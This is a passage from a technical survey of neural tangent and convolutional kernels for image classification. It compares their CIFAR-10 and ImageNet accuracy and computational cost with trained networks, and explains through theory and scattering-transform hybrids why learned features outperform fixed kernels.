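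Dropping that link lets the designer choose operations for convenience. For example, Shankar and colleagues replace κ₁ with a normalised Gaussian kernel, which for unit vectors is e^(cos θ − 1). At 60 degrees it gives 0.607, almost the same as the 0.609 from ReLU. They found the Gaussian kernel slightly faster and more numerically stable. On CIFAR-10, the compositional kernels are much more accurate than the CNTK, even though the CNTK comes from the more fully trained network.

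### When the equivalence holds

Arora and colleagues prove that a finite, fully connected ReLU network makes nearly the same predictions as its NTK if it is wide enough, is trained on squared error in infinitely small steps, and starts with outputs close to zero. The required width grows as the number of training images increases and as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table shrinks. That eigenvalue is close to zero if two training images are nearly identical, which can make the required width very large.

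Their proof requires great width even for the initial kernel. With L hidden layers, the width that guarantees an error of at most (L + 1)ε grows like L⁶/ε⁴, which is 10 billion for L = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Real layers usually have hundreds or thousands of units. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so networks far narrower than this may already be close to the limit. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite results that the initial kernel remains highly random if the network is deep relative to its width.

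Whether the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing the output by m instead of √m makes each derivative of order 1/m. Every weight then has to move by an amount of order 1 to fit the labels, so the kernel changes however wide the network is. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe a scaling for deeper networks, known as μP, that also keeps feature learning at infinite width.

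Classifiers often train on cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, instead of squared error. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that the network's kernel then cannot stay close to the NTK throughout training. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit, and small changes to the weights cannot produce that growth. The approximation can still hold for a limited time, and Bietti and Mairal cite some evidence that it is most relevant early in training and for the outermost layers.

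Arora and colleagues compared CNTKs with convolutional networks of 1,024 channels per layer. To match the theory, they used squared error and left out data augmentation and batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's outputs across a group of images. The best network was still about 6 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best kernel. The researchers attribute the gap to finite width, but part of it may come from the training step sizes, which they chose for accuracy and which were larger than the theory assumes.

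## How accurate are convolutional kernels, and what stops them at ImageNet?

Convolutional kernels are the most accurate fixed features on CIFAR-10. The exact CNTK reached 77.4% in 2019, and Adlam, Lee and colleagues reached 91.2% with a related kernel in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023). That is 4 points above the best linear classifier on image patches and 5 points below a trained network of similar design. On ImageNet, the kernels require far too much computation at the usual image size.

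### The CIFAR-10 record, step by step

| Year | Kernel | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CNTK, 11 layers | Exact computation, global average pooling | 77.4% |
| 2019 | Convolutional NNGP kernel | Local average pooling, mirrored training images | 82.2% |
| 2019 | Convolutional NNGP kernel | First layer made of training patches | 88.9% |
| 2020 | Myrtle compositional kernel | Whitened images, pooling between layers | 89.8% |
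| 2023 | Tuned Myrtle kernel | Training set enlarged twentyfold | 91.2% |

Arora and colleagues computed the CNTK for networks of 3 to 21 layers. Without pooling, accuracy stayed between 64% and 66% at every depth. Global average pooling raised it to 70.5% with 3 layers and to 77.4% with 11. The 11-layer result was 10 points above the best earlier result for a fixed kernel.

Convolutional kernels are most accurate when they pool over only part of the image. Li and colleagues varied the pooling range in a CNTK with eight convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 66.3% with no pooling, 77.1% when pooling covers shifts of up to 4 pixels, 79.8% at 12 pixels and 77.4% at the full 32. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of centred clothes, the best range is only 4 pixels. Adding a mirrored copy of every CIFAR-10 training image brings the best CNTK to 81.4% and the best NNGP kernel to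 82.2%.

Li and colleagues then put a layer of patch filters in front of the kernel. They cut 2,048 patches of 5 by 5 pixels from the training images, whitened them, and used them and their mirror images as filters. They applied a soft threshold to the positive and negative responses, which gives 8,192 channels per image for the kernel to compare instead of the pixels. Accuracy rises to 88.4% for the CNTK and 88.9% for the NNGP kernel. These are the best results from grids of 20 to 36 settings scored on the test images, so they are slightly optimistic, though neighbouring settings usually differ by less than a percentage point.

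Shankar and colleagues built their compositional kernels on the "Myrtle" networks, a family of plain convolutional networks by David Page. They whitened the whole image instead of adding patches. With 5, 7 and 10 layers, the kernels reach 85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5% accuracy. Using the Gaussian formula in place of the ReLU one gives 88.2%, and mirrored training images give 89.8%. About half a point of these figures comes from two refinements. The first computes the whitening from randomly altered copies of the images. The second blends each training image's true label with the label the classifier predicts when it leaves that image out.

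These kernels' large lead over the CNTK may have little to do with the kernel type, because the layers and preprocessing also differ. When Li and colleagues used the same layers for both types, the best results differed by less than a percentage point. Whitening seems to matter much more. Without it, the 5-layer Myrtle kernel drops to 77.7%, below the 80.8% that Li and colleagues' NNGP kernel reaches without patches or mirrored images.

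The last gain, of 1.4 points to 91.2%, came from both adding training images and tuning the design of the Myrtle kernel. Adlam and colleagues turned the 50,000 original images into a million by making altered copies. Each copy gets one random change, for example to its colour, brightness or sharpness, then a random shift of up to 4 pixels, and is sometimes mirrored.

A kernel without pooling gained more from the enlarged set than the kernel with pooling. Earlier researchers had averaged many classifiers of this kind, each trained on its own altered version of the dataset, and reached 73.2% accuracy. Adlam and colleagues fitted a single classifier to all million images and reached 81.3%. A kernel with pooling should gain less, because pooling already has much the same effect as adding shifted copies of the images.

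*Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) reported that 91.2% was still the record for a fixed kernel in October 2024. Its own method reaches 94.5%, and an earlier version in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) reaches 92.7%. Both work with similarities throughout and contain no neural network, but training adjusts the similarities in every layer to the labels, so both methods learn features.

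### Trained networks of the same design

Shankar and colleagues also trained the 10-layer Myrtle network in the ordinary way, so the Myrtle kernels can be compared directly with a trained network. The table compares the network's results with those of the best kernel for each kind of training set. CIFAR-10.1 is the set of about 2,000 new photographs on which patch-based classifiers lost more than 12 points.

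| Training images | Kernel, CIFAR-10 | Network, CIFAR-10 | Kernel, CIFAR-10.1 | Network, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 88.2% | 91.2% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| With mirrored copies | 89.8% | 93.4% | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| With more varied copies | 91.2% | 96.0% | 79.4% | 89.8% |

The last row is the least even comparison. Its kernel has the tuned design, and its network trained on images with a square blanked out, which Adlam and colleagues did not use. A network can also train on new random versions of the images in every pass, with almost no extra computation, while the kernel uses a fixed set of 20 versions per image. In the first two rows, where the training images are the same, the network is more accurate by 3.0 and 3.6 points on CIFAR-10.

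The gaps are wider on the new photographs, but kernels lose about as much accuracy there as equally accurate networks do. The kernel and the network that both score 91.2% on the old test images score 79.4% and 79.9% on the new ones, a difference of about ten photographs. At 89.8% on the old images, the kernel scores 78.3% on the new ones and a 5-layer Myrtle network scores 79.0%.

In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the trained network beats the CNTK only when it is deep enough. With pooling, the CNTK scores 70.5% and the network 63.8% at 3 layers, but at 11 layers the CNTK scores 77.4% and the network 82.9%. A training problem may explain part of the shallow network's deficit, because the 3-layer version without pooling failed to fit its training images.

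Training problems also complicate the comparison on CIFAR-100. Without mirrored images, the Myrtle kernel reaches 65.3% accuracy and the network 64.7%. With them, the kernel reaches 68.2% and the network 71.4%, or 74.7% with batch normalisation. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the network without batch normalisation trained unstably. The kernel avoids this problem because its coefficients are the only solution to a system of linear equations.

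### Up to five million images

Adlam and colleagues also measured how kernels improve with more data than CIFAR-10 has. They used CIFAR-5m, a collection of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted three kinds of kernel to training sets of increasing size, starting with ten images. The largest runs gave these accuracies:

| Kernel | Training images | Synthetic test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
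|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 million | 78.6% | 69.9% | 54.1% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 5 million | 86.5% | 83.4% | 71.9% |
| Myrtle, 10 layers | 1.6 million | 89.5% | 89.1% | 79.1% |

Beyond the smallest training sets, the squared error on test images follows a power law, falling in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of training images and α is a constant for each kernel and test set. With α = 0.3, ten times as many images would halve the error. The pattern holds over four to five orders of magnitude, and α is larger for the more elaborate kernels. Extra data therefore helps the Myrtle kernel most, and cannot easily make up for a weaker kernel. The kernel without pooling is less accurate on CIFAR-10 after five million synthetic images than the Myrtle kernel is after 50,000 real ones.

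Adlam and colleagues take these curves to suggest that kernels could still improve considerably with more data. But the synthetic images may also limit accuracy. A trained 18-layer residual network that the paper cites for CIFAR-5m scores 89.4% on the synthetic test images and 89.0% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the Myrtle kernel. The kernel also did better on CIFAR-10 with a million altered copies of real images, although that result came from the tuned version.

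As a step towards ImageNet, Adlam and colleagues tested the tuned kernel on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes and 500 training images per class, at 64 by 64 pixels. The kernel classifies 44.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. They cite accuracies of 43.1% for an 18-layer residual network and 45.4% for ConvMixer, a more recent design, both trained without data augmentation.

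That choice of networks favours the kernel. Adlam and colleagues say that few papers report results without augmentation, because nearly everyone uses it to train image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised the Myrtle network's accuracy from 91.2% to 96.0%, and on CIFAR-100 mirroring alone added almost 7 points. The kernel therefore matches networks trained without this standard technique, on a dataset with a twelfth as many images as ImageNet and much less detail in each.

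### What the computation costs

Filling the table of similarities for CIFAR-10 takes less than one minute on a graphics processor (GPU) with a plain Gaussian kernel on whole images. Adlam and colleagues put the time for the Myrtle kernel at about 300 GPU hours, but that kernel lowers the error from about 40% to about 10%. The computing time depends on the software and the kernel. Milsom and colleagues cite 508 hours for a 10-layer Myrtle kernel in a standard library, and Shankar and colleagues needed about 1,000 hours for their largest tables.

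With 60,000 images there are 1.8 billion pairs, so 300 hours comes to about 0.6 milliseconds per pair. Each pair is fast to compute, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. The time per pair and the size of the position tables used to compute the kernel both grow with the square of the number of pixels. A pair of 224 by 224 images therefore takes 2,401 times as long as a pair of 32 by 32 images.

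Scaling up the 300 hours gives a rough idea of the cost of larger problems:

| Training set | Pairs, relative to CIFAR-10 | Time per pair, relative to CIFAR-10 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| CIFAR-10, enlarged twentyfold | 400 | 1 | 120,000 |
| CIFAR-5m, 1.6 million images | 1,024 | 1 | 307,000 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 pixels | 576 | 1 | 173,000 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 64 pixels | 576 | 16 | 2.8 million |
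| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 576 | 2,401 | 415 million |

Resolution is therefore the main obstacle. ImageNet has fewer training images than the largest Myrtle run used, and computing the kernel at 32 pixels would take less compute than that run. At full resolution, it would take one GPU about 47,000 years. By contrast, the network that Milsom and colleagues trained for comparison takes about 45 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, or 15 hours for all 1,200 passes, and reaches 94.6% accuracy.

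Classifying a new image is also slow, because the classifier has to compare it with every training image. At 0.6 milliseconds per pair, a classifier with a million training images needs about ten minutes on one GPU to label one small image. With the 1.2 million ImageNet images at full resolution, labeling one image would take about 20 days.

Many researchers avoid the problem by shrinking their images. For example, *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) reduces medical images from 224 to 32 pixels before computing its kernels. But shrinking removes detail that the classifier could use. On Tiny ImageNet, Adlam and colleagues found that the kernel is more accurate at 64 pixels than at 32, and improves faster as the training set grows.

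Storage is a separate problem that depends only on the number of images. Five million images have 25 trillion pairwise similarities, which take up 200 terabytes at 8 bytes each. The similarity matrix is symmetric, so Adlam and colleagues stored only half of it, about 100 terabytes in some 500,000 blocks. Different machines can compute the blocks without communicating.

Finding the classifier's coefficients then requires solving a system of equations as large as the table. Solving it directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images. Adlam and colleagues instead used conjugate gradients, a method that starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Each step multiplies the table by a list of numbers, and many machines can share that work. ImageNet would add to the work because each class needs its own coefficients, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes while CIFAR-10 has 10.

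Data augmentation multiplies the memory and computing time required. Shankar and colleagues calculate that using 100 versions of each training image would make the table 10,000 times as large and could slow a direct solution by a factor of a million.

### What approximations save and lose

Sketching avoids most of the comparisons by giving each image a list of random features that approximate the kernel, as random cosines do for the Gaussian kernel. The work then grows in proportion to the number of images instead of its square. Adlam and colleagues note that sketching sometimes speeds up neural kernels without lowering accuracy, but faster versions are often less accurate, so they computed the kernel exactly.

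The CNTK is the inner product of two gradients in an infinitely wide network. Arora and colleagues found that the more obvious way to approximate it, using gradients from a network of ordinary width as features, was much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the exact kernel. Even on the simple task of telling airplanes from cars, replacing a network with its linear approximation can lower accuracy by 5 points.

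Small errors in the table **K** matter because the classifier computes its coefficients as α = (**K** + λI)⁻¹y, which divides each component of the labels by the matching eigenvalue of **K** plus λ. If an eigenvalue is 0.001 and λ is close to zero, that component is multiplied by about 1,000. An error of 0.001 in the eigenvalue can then halve the result or make it far larger. The eigenvalues of neural kernels span several orders of magnitude, so many are small compared with the largest. Adlam and colleagues needed high numerical precision for this reason, and they cite evidence that merely storing the similarities with 32 bits instead of 64 lowers accuracy.

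Adlam and colleagues also tested four approximations that keep exact similarities but use only part of the table. Some compare every image with a limited set of reference images, and others divide the training images into groups and ignore most of the similarities between groups. On 1.6 million synthetic images, all four became more accurate as the reference set or the groups grew. With reference sets or groups of 50,000 images, close to the largest system an ordinary processor can solve, they were still clearly less accurate than the full solution. None of these methods reduces the computation needed for each comparison, and the researchers consider such a reduction necessary for further progress.

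None of these papers reports a neural kernel's accuracy on the full ImageNet. Thiry and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested the earlier convolutional kernels there, and in 2023 Adlam and colleagues tested on Tiny ImageNet but not the full dataset. The ImageNet results for fixed features therefore still come from methods that need less computation. Fisher vectors reach 54.3% and SimplePatch reaches 36.0%.

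### How much of the accuracy comes from the training images?

The kernel formulas contain no data, but the best results on CIFAR-10 all use whitening or patches computed from the training images. Thiry and colleagues collected results for four handcrafted methods with and without this step:

| Method | Without training-image statistics | With them | Gain | What the training images supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
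| Myrtle kernel, 5 layers | 77.7% | 85.8% | 8.1 | Whitening |
| SimplePatch | 78.6% | 86.7% | 8.1 | Patches |
| Convolutional kernel network, 2 layers | 81.1% | 86.2% | 5.1 | Patches |
| NNGP kernel with local pooling | 82.2% | 88.9% | 6.7 | Patches |

The convolutional kernel network, an older method, approximates a kernel with a moderate number of features at each layer. Thiry and colleagues also list a linearised neural network, which gains 13.2 points, but that comparison is with full training on the labels.

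The first two rows are the clearest tests because each changes a single step. Shankar and colleagues replaced whitening with a rescaling of the pixel values, and Thiry and colleagues replaced patches with random noise. The NNGP kernel's 6.7-point gain is harder to interpret because adding patches gave it an extra layer of filters. Li and colleagues did not try the same layer with random filters, so some of the gain may come from the layer itself.

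The best of these methods reaches 82.2% on CIFAR-10 when its features are built without the training images. Scattering features, which come from a quite different theory, reach 81.5% with a Gaussian classifier. About 82% is the highest accuracy that any data-independent features described so far have reached.

The Myrtle kernels use ZCA whitening, whose output still looks like an image. Like the whitening in SimplePatch, it makes comparisons depend less on overall brightness and more on edges and fine texture.

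Removing ZCA lowers the accuracy of the trained 5-layer Myrtle network by only 2.0 points, from 89.8% to 87.8%, compared with 8.1 points for the kernel. This is probably because training can adjust the network's first filters to reduce the influence of brightness, whereas the kernel is fixed, so brightness keeps whatever weight it has in the pixels.

Whitening and patches use no labels, and they capture little that is specific to CIFAR-10. SimplePatch lost only 0.4 points when its patches came from ImageNet. The design of the kernels is more closely tied to the benchmark. Page developed the Myrtle networks for CIFAR-10, and Shankar and colleagues show that a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 strongly predicts the matching kernel's accuracy, so choosing a good network for this dataset usually means choosing a good kernel too.

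Adlam and colleagues tuned the kernel directly, comparing versions using 1,280 training examples. They varied the nonlinear function, the scale of the random weights, the filter sizes, the number of layers between poolings, the normalisation and the strength of the whitening. Such choices can matter as much as patches do. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing only the pooling range shifted accuracy by more than 13 points, and the best range depended on how far objects were from the centre of the picture.

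This is a small amount of tuning compared with training the millions of weights in a network, and the kernel's formula stays fixed once the search is over. But the 91.2% accuracy comes from a kernel designed for CIFAR-10, and a new kind of image might need another search. Adlam and colleagues used the same design on Tiny ImageNet, so its 44.7% accuracy there better indicates how well the kernel works on images it wasn't tuned for.

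## Why do learned features win, and how little learning closes the gap?

The best fixed kernel labels 91.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a trained network of similar design labels 96.0%. The gap is much wider on ImageNet. Trained networks do better partly because a fixed kernel has to spread its training examples over every possible combination of inputs, while training can find the few combinations that are related to the labels. When researchers add learned parts to a scattering transform one at a time, most of the gap closes once training can choose how to combine the channels, which are the maps that different filters produce from the same image.

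### What it costs to treat all directions alike

A kernel is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to two images, as points in the space of pixel values, leaves their similarity unchanged. Such a rotation mixes pixel values from all over the image rather than turning the picture. The Gaussian kernel on whole images and the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth are both rotation-invariant.

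Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out how many examples such a kernel needs. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, that d is very large, and that performance is measured by squared error. A kernel then needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn the degree-k part of a function, which consists of products of k input coordinates. With noticeably fewer examples, the kernel does no better on that part than a constant guess, whatever coefficients it uses. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit, so its error falls in steps, one degree at a time.

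A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values. There are 4,720,128 products of two values and about 4.8 billion products of three, but only 50,000 training images.

A counting argument shows why the number of products matters. The kernel's prediction is α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x), a mixture of n fixed shapes, one per training image. These mixtures span at most n dimensions, while the purely quadratic functions on the sphere span 4,720,127. (This is one fewer than the number of products, because the squares of the inputs add up to a constant on the sphere.) The kernel and the distribution of inputs are the same in every direction, so on average the mixtures can capture the same share of the variance of every purely quadratic function. With 50,000 images, that share is at most about 1%.

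A network can learn to give some input directions more weight than others. Suppose the target is σ(w·x), a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a nonlinear function. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on one neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, or roughly 25,000 for d = 3,072 if the unknown constant is 1. A rotation-invariant kernel's error stays above some positive level if the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of d, however large that power is. This comparison gives the network an advantage because it has exactly the same form as the target. Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general guarantee in 2019 for targets that depend on several directions. Theorists have since proved that the first layer of a two-layer network can find the relevant directions if the inputs follow a normal distribution.

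### Why photographs are easier than the theorem assumes

Photographs are far from evenly spread over a sphere. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variation lies in a few smooth patterns of light and dark. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, study a simplified version of this situation. The label depends on only d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs vary r times as much along those directions as along the others. The number of examples a kernel needs then depends on an effective dimension:

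d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

For example, if d = 3,072, d₀ = 50 and r = 5, the effective dimension is 123, and a quadratic target needs on the order of 15,000 examples instead of 9.4 million. These numbers are only rough guides, because the theorem describes how they grow as d becomes large. Still, they show how a kernel can work well on images without learning features, provided the directions that vary most are also the ones that determine the label.

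To test this explanation, Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets. This makes the images vary more evenly in all directions. On the clean images, a two-layer network and the matching kernels were about equally accurate. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less.

Whitening also evens out the variation between directions, yet it raised a convolutional kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 points. It probably works better than adding noise because it strengthens details that help identify objects, such as edges, while the noise carries no information.

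Convolutional kernels soften the limit in another way, by comparing small patches, which means they are not rotation-invariant. With one convolutional layer and global average pooling, a kernel can represent only functions that apply the same rule to every patch and add up the results. A 6-by-6 colour patch has only 5,886 distinct products of two values, which 50,000 images can easily cover. The restriction is useful because the products it leaves out, such as a pixel in the top left corner times one in the bottom right, rarely matter on their own.

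But recognising an object also requires combining patterns from different patches, and the number of combinations grows again with each layer. Convolution helps trained networks too, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that at least two studies found a larger gap between networks and kernels when both were convolutional.

### Learning simple features first

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, prove a separation that covers every kernel, including the CNTK. Their targets have the form

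H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x))

where F is a simple function with a few outputs, G is a more complicated function of those outputs, and α is a small number. In one of their examples, F consists of two weighted sums of the inputs and G is a polynomial of degree 10. With 3,072 inputs there are about 2 × 10²⁸ products of ten values. Once a network has found the two sums, however, a degree-10 polynomial in them has only 66 coefficients.

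The network is a residual network with two hidden layers and a shortcut that passes the first layer's output directly to the end, as well as to the second layer. During training, the first layer learns F approximately, and the second uses that result to learn G. The two layers have to learn at the same time, because if the first layer trained alone and then stayed fixed, it would keep an error of about α that the second layer might be unable to correct.

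Suppose N examples are enough for this network to reach a squared error of α^3.9. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for any fixed degree k of at least 2 and a large enough number of inputs, there are families of targets that a kernel can't learn well even with about N^(k/2) examples. Its error stays above α² for at least 99% of the targets. The kernel has to be the same for all of them, since a kernel designed for one target H, such as K(x, x′) = H(x)H(x′), can learn it from a single example with a nonzero label.

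Allen-Zhu and Li compare F to the 85% of CIFAR-10 that kernels could classify at the time, and G to the further 11% that residual networks got right. This is only an analogy, because they constructed the targets for the proof and nobody has shown that the difference between cats and dogs has this form. The theorem shows that learning in layers can require far fewer examples, but not how much of the gap on photographs this explains.

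### Kernels that learn their features

A recursive feature machine is a kernel method that adjusts its own measure of similarity to the labels. It uses a kernel such as

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / s)

where s sets the width and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a predictor f by kernel ridge regression. In the first round M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally.
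2. Compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at every training input. It is largest along the directions in which a small change to the input changes the prediction most.
3. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training set, and return to step 1.

For example, the target x₁² has gradient (2x₁, 0, …, 0). An accurate first fit would give an M with a single nonzero entry, in the top left corner, and the next kernel would depend only on x₁. With few examples, the first fit is poor, and its gradients are only somewhat larger along x₁ than along other directions. The new M still stretches the x₁ direction relative to the others. In Ghorbani and colleagues' terms, this increases r, which lowers the effective dimension and makes the next fit easier.

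M depends on the labels, so these features are learned, but the predictor is still a weighted sum of similarities. The same is true of the deep kernel machines that beat the best fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 by more than 3 points. Much of the gap between kernels and networks therefore comes from keeping the kernel fixed.

Trained networks may do something similar. According to a conjecture called the neural feature ansatz, the weights of each layer end up emphasising the same directions as the average in step 3, computed for that layer's inputs. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes an alternative derived from first principles, so the exact rule is still being researched.

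### Learned layers on top of a scattering transform

These theorems explain why learning helps, but not which parts of an image classifier need to be learned. A scattering transform is a good starting point for finding out because it handles small shifts and deformations without learning.

In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko added three learned 1×1 layers after the scattering transform. Each layer computes weighted sums of the channels at each position, using the same weights everywhere, and sets negative results to zero. It can combine "strong horizontal edge" with "fine vertical texture" at one position, but it cannot compare that position with its neighbours. With 16-pixel windows, the three layers turn the 1,251 scattering channels at each position into 1,024 learned ones. A classifier with two hidden layers then combines all the positions.

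The network reaches 57.0% top-1 and 79.6% top-5, about the same as AlexNet's 56.9% and 80.1%. A similar classifier applied directly to scattering features reaches 42.0% top-1, so the 1×1 layers add about 15 points. Unlike AlexNet, whose early layers combine information from increasingly large areas, this network processes each window separately until the final classifier.

The researchers also took the Fourier transform of the first learned layer's weights as a function of the wavelets' angles. Setting 80% of the coefficients to zero, without retraining, lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The layer's energy is mostly at low frequencies, so it roughly averages over neighbouring directions, which makes its output less sensitive to small rotations. Fixed filters across angles can also do this, but they added only about one point on CIFAR-10. Most of the 15 points probably come from other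 combinations of channels.

In a second experiment, Oyallon and colleagues used 8-pixel windows and replaced the 1×1 layers with a ten-layer residual network, which also learns spatial filters. This hybrid's top-5 error on ImageNet is 11.4%, compared with 11.1% for an ordinary 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) that they trained in the same way. The fixed transform can therefore replace the earliest layers with almost no loss of accuracy. The hybrid has more learned parameters than ResNet-18, 12.8 million compared with 11.7 million. On CIFAR-10, the best hybrid reaches 93.1% accuracy, about 3 points less than the best fully trained network in their comparison.

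### One learned dictionary

Three 1×1 layers are still hard to interpret. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues replaced them with an operation that has a clear mathematical purpose, called sparse coding. At each position, it approximates the list of scattering coefficients β by adding up a few patterns from a dictionary. The dictionary is a matrix D with one pattern per column, each scaled to length 1. The code α gives the amount of each pattern and minimises

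½‖Dα − β‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …), with every αₘ ≥ 0

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many patterns in large amounts. A larger λ gives a code with more zeros.

The network finds the code step by step, starting from zero:

αₙ = max(0, αₙ₋₁ + Dᵀ(β − Dαₙ₋₁) − λₙ)

β − Dαₙ₋₁ is the part of the input that the current code does not reproduce. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each pattern matches this remainder. The step adds these matches to the code, subtracts a threshold λₙ and sets negative values to zero. The threshold starts high and falls to the final λ, so the best-matching patterns enter the code first. Each step has the same form as a neural network layer, and 12 steps make up the coding part of the network.

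A small example has two patterns, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an input β = (2, 0), which is twice d₁.

| Step | Remainder | Match with d₁ | Match with d₂ | Threshold | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | (0.8, 0) |
| 2 | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.8 | (1.2, 0) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0) |

The final code uses only d₁. A single layer with a threshold of 0.5 would give (1.5, 0.7), which also uses d₂ because it resembles the input, even though it isn't needed. The repeated steps avoid this because d₁ accounts for the input before d₂ passes the threshold.

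For ImageNet, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues first reduce the scattering channels to 256 with a learned linear step. Their dictionary has 2,048 patterns, or about half a million numbers, and gradient descent fits it to the labels together with the classifier. A linear classifier then reaches 51.6% top-1 and 73.7% top-5 accuracy, up from 26.1% and 44.7% without the sparse code. With two hidden layers in the classifier, accuracy rises to 59.2% and 81.0%, slightly better than AlexNet. The linear step matters much less, since removing it or replacing it with one computed without labels lowers accuracy by less than 2 points.

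Only about 4% of the code's entries are nonzero, and the approximation Dα differs from the input by about half the input's norm. This loss of information seems to help classification. When the researchers gave the classifier Dα instead of α, top-5 accuracy was 79.3%, still 14 points higher than with the scattering features alone. Dα has 256 channels, so the extra accuracy can't come from having more features. The researchers conclude that the sparse code removes variation within classes that carries little information about the label.

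Zarka, Thiry and colleagues also tried a less restricted network. The formula uses D twice, once to reconstruct the input and once, as Dᵀ, to match patterns against the remainder. Replacing Dᵀ with a separate learned matrix Wᵀ raised top-5 accuracy from 81.0% to 83.7%, and top-1 from 59.2% to 62.8%. But the layers' output then did not come close to minimising the expression above, so they no longer computed the sparse code and the explanation of what they do no longer applied. The team kept the less accurate version because they could analyse it.

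Even for that version, the evidence is empirical, because the convergence theorem requires a certain measure of overlap between the patterns to be below ½, and in the trained network it is about 60. The steps still converge well in practice, and after 12 of them the squared error of the code is about 2% of its squared length.

### Mixing channels at every scale

All of these networks compute the whole scattering transform first and then learn. Zarka, Guth and Mallat put the learning inside the transform. They keep the wavelets fixed, but after each round of wavelet filtering, a learned matrix combines the channels at each position and reduces their number. The next round of wavelets then filters the combined channels.

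A second version adds a thresholding step to each round. This step expands the channels with another learned matrix, shrinks every value towards zero by a fixed amount, and maps the result back with the matrix's transpose. Only the final classifier has learned offsets.

| What training adjusts | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on standard scattering | 72.3% | 27.0% | 45.9% |
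| Also channel mixing in every round | 87.2% | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Also matrices for thresholding | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.4% |
| The same, with a one-sided threshold | 92.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary residual network | 91.2% | 69.8% | 89.1% |

The residual networks in the last row are ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet. The one-sided threshold also sets all negative values to zero.

The best version makes about half as many top-5 errors on ImageNet as the networks that add a dictionary or 1×1 layers after the transform. Zarka, Guth and Mallat conclude that learning has to take place at each scale. However, the ten-layer hybrid reaches nearly the same accuracy even though all its learned layers come after an 8-pixel scattering transform. Learning at the finest scales therefore seems unnecessary if a network can still learn spatial filters at the coarser ones.

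Zarka, Guth and Mallat explain the improvement by distinguishing separation, which moves the class averages apart, from concentration, which reduces the spread within each class. The Fisher ratio measures both effects together. On CIFAR-10 it is 12 for standard scattering, 20 with channel mixing, and over 40 with thresholding. A higher ratio doesn't always mean better accuracy, since the ordinary threshold gives a higher ratio than the one-sided threshold but also more errors. In trained networks, this process can continue until all training images of a class have nearly the same features, which is called neural collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe this state as the limit towards which training drives the features, where a linear classifier can easily separate the classes.

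### Phase collapse

Guth, Zarka and Mallat revised their own explanation in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (2021). They argue that thresholding is unnecessary and that the modulus is mainly responsible for separating the classes.

Moving an image slightly changes the phase of a wavelet response but hardly changes its strength. The phase records where the crests of a ripple lie under the filter. If the objects in a class can appear anywhere within a small area, all phases are equally likely, so the average response for the class is zero. Taking the modulus removes the phase, a step called phase collapse.

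An example with two classes and one feature shows why thresholding can't replace the absolute value. The feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in class A, and +3 or −3 in class B. Both classes average zero, so a linear classifier can't separate them. Taking absolute values gives 1 for class A and 3 for class B. A soft threshold of ½ shrinks each value towards zero but keeps its sign, which leaves ±½ and ±2½, and both averages are still zero.

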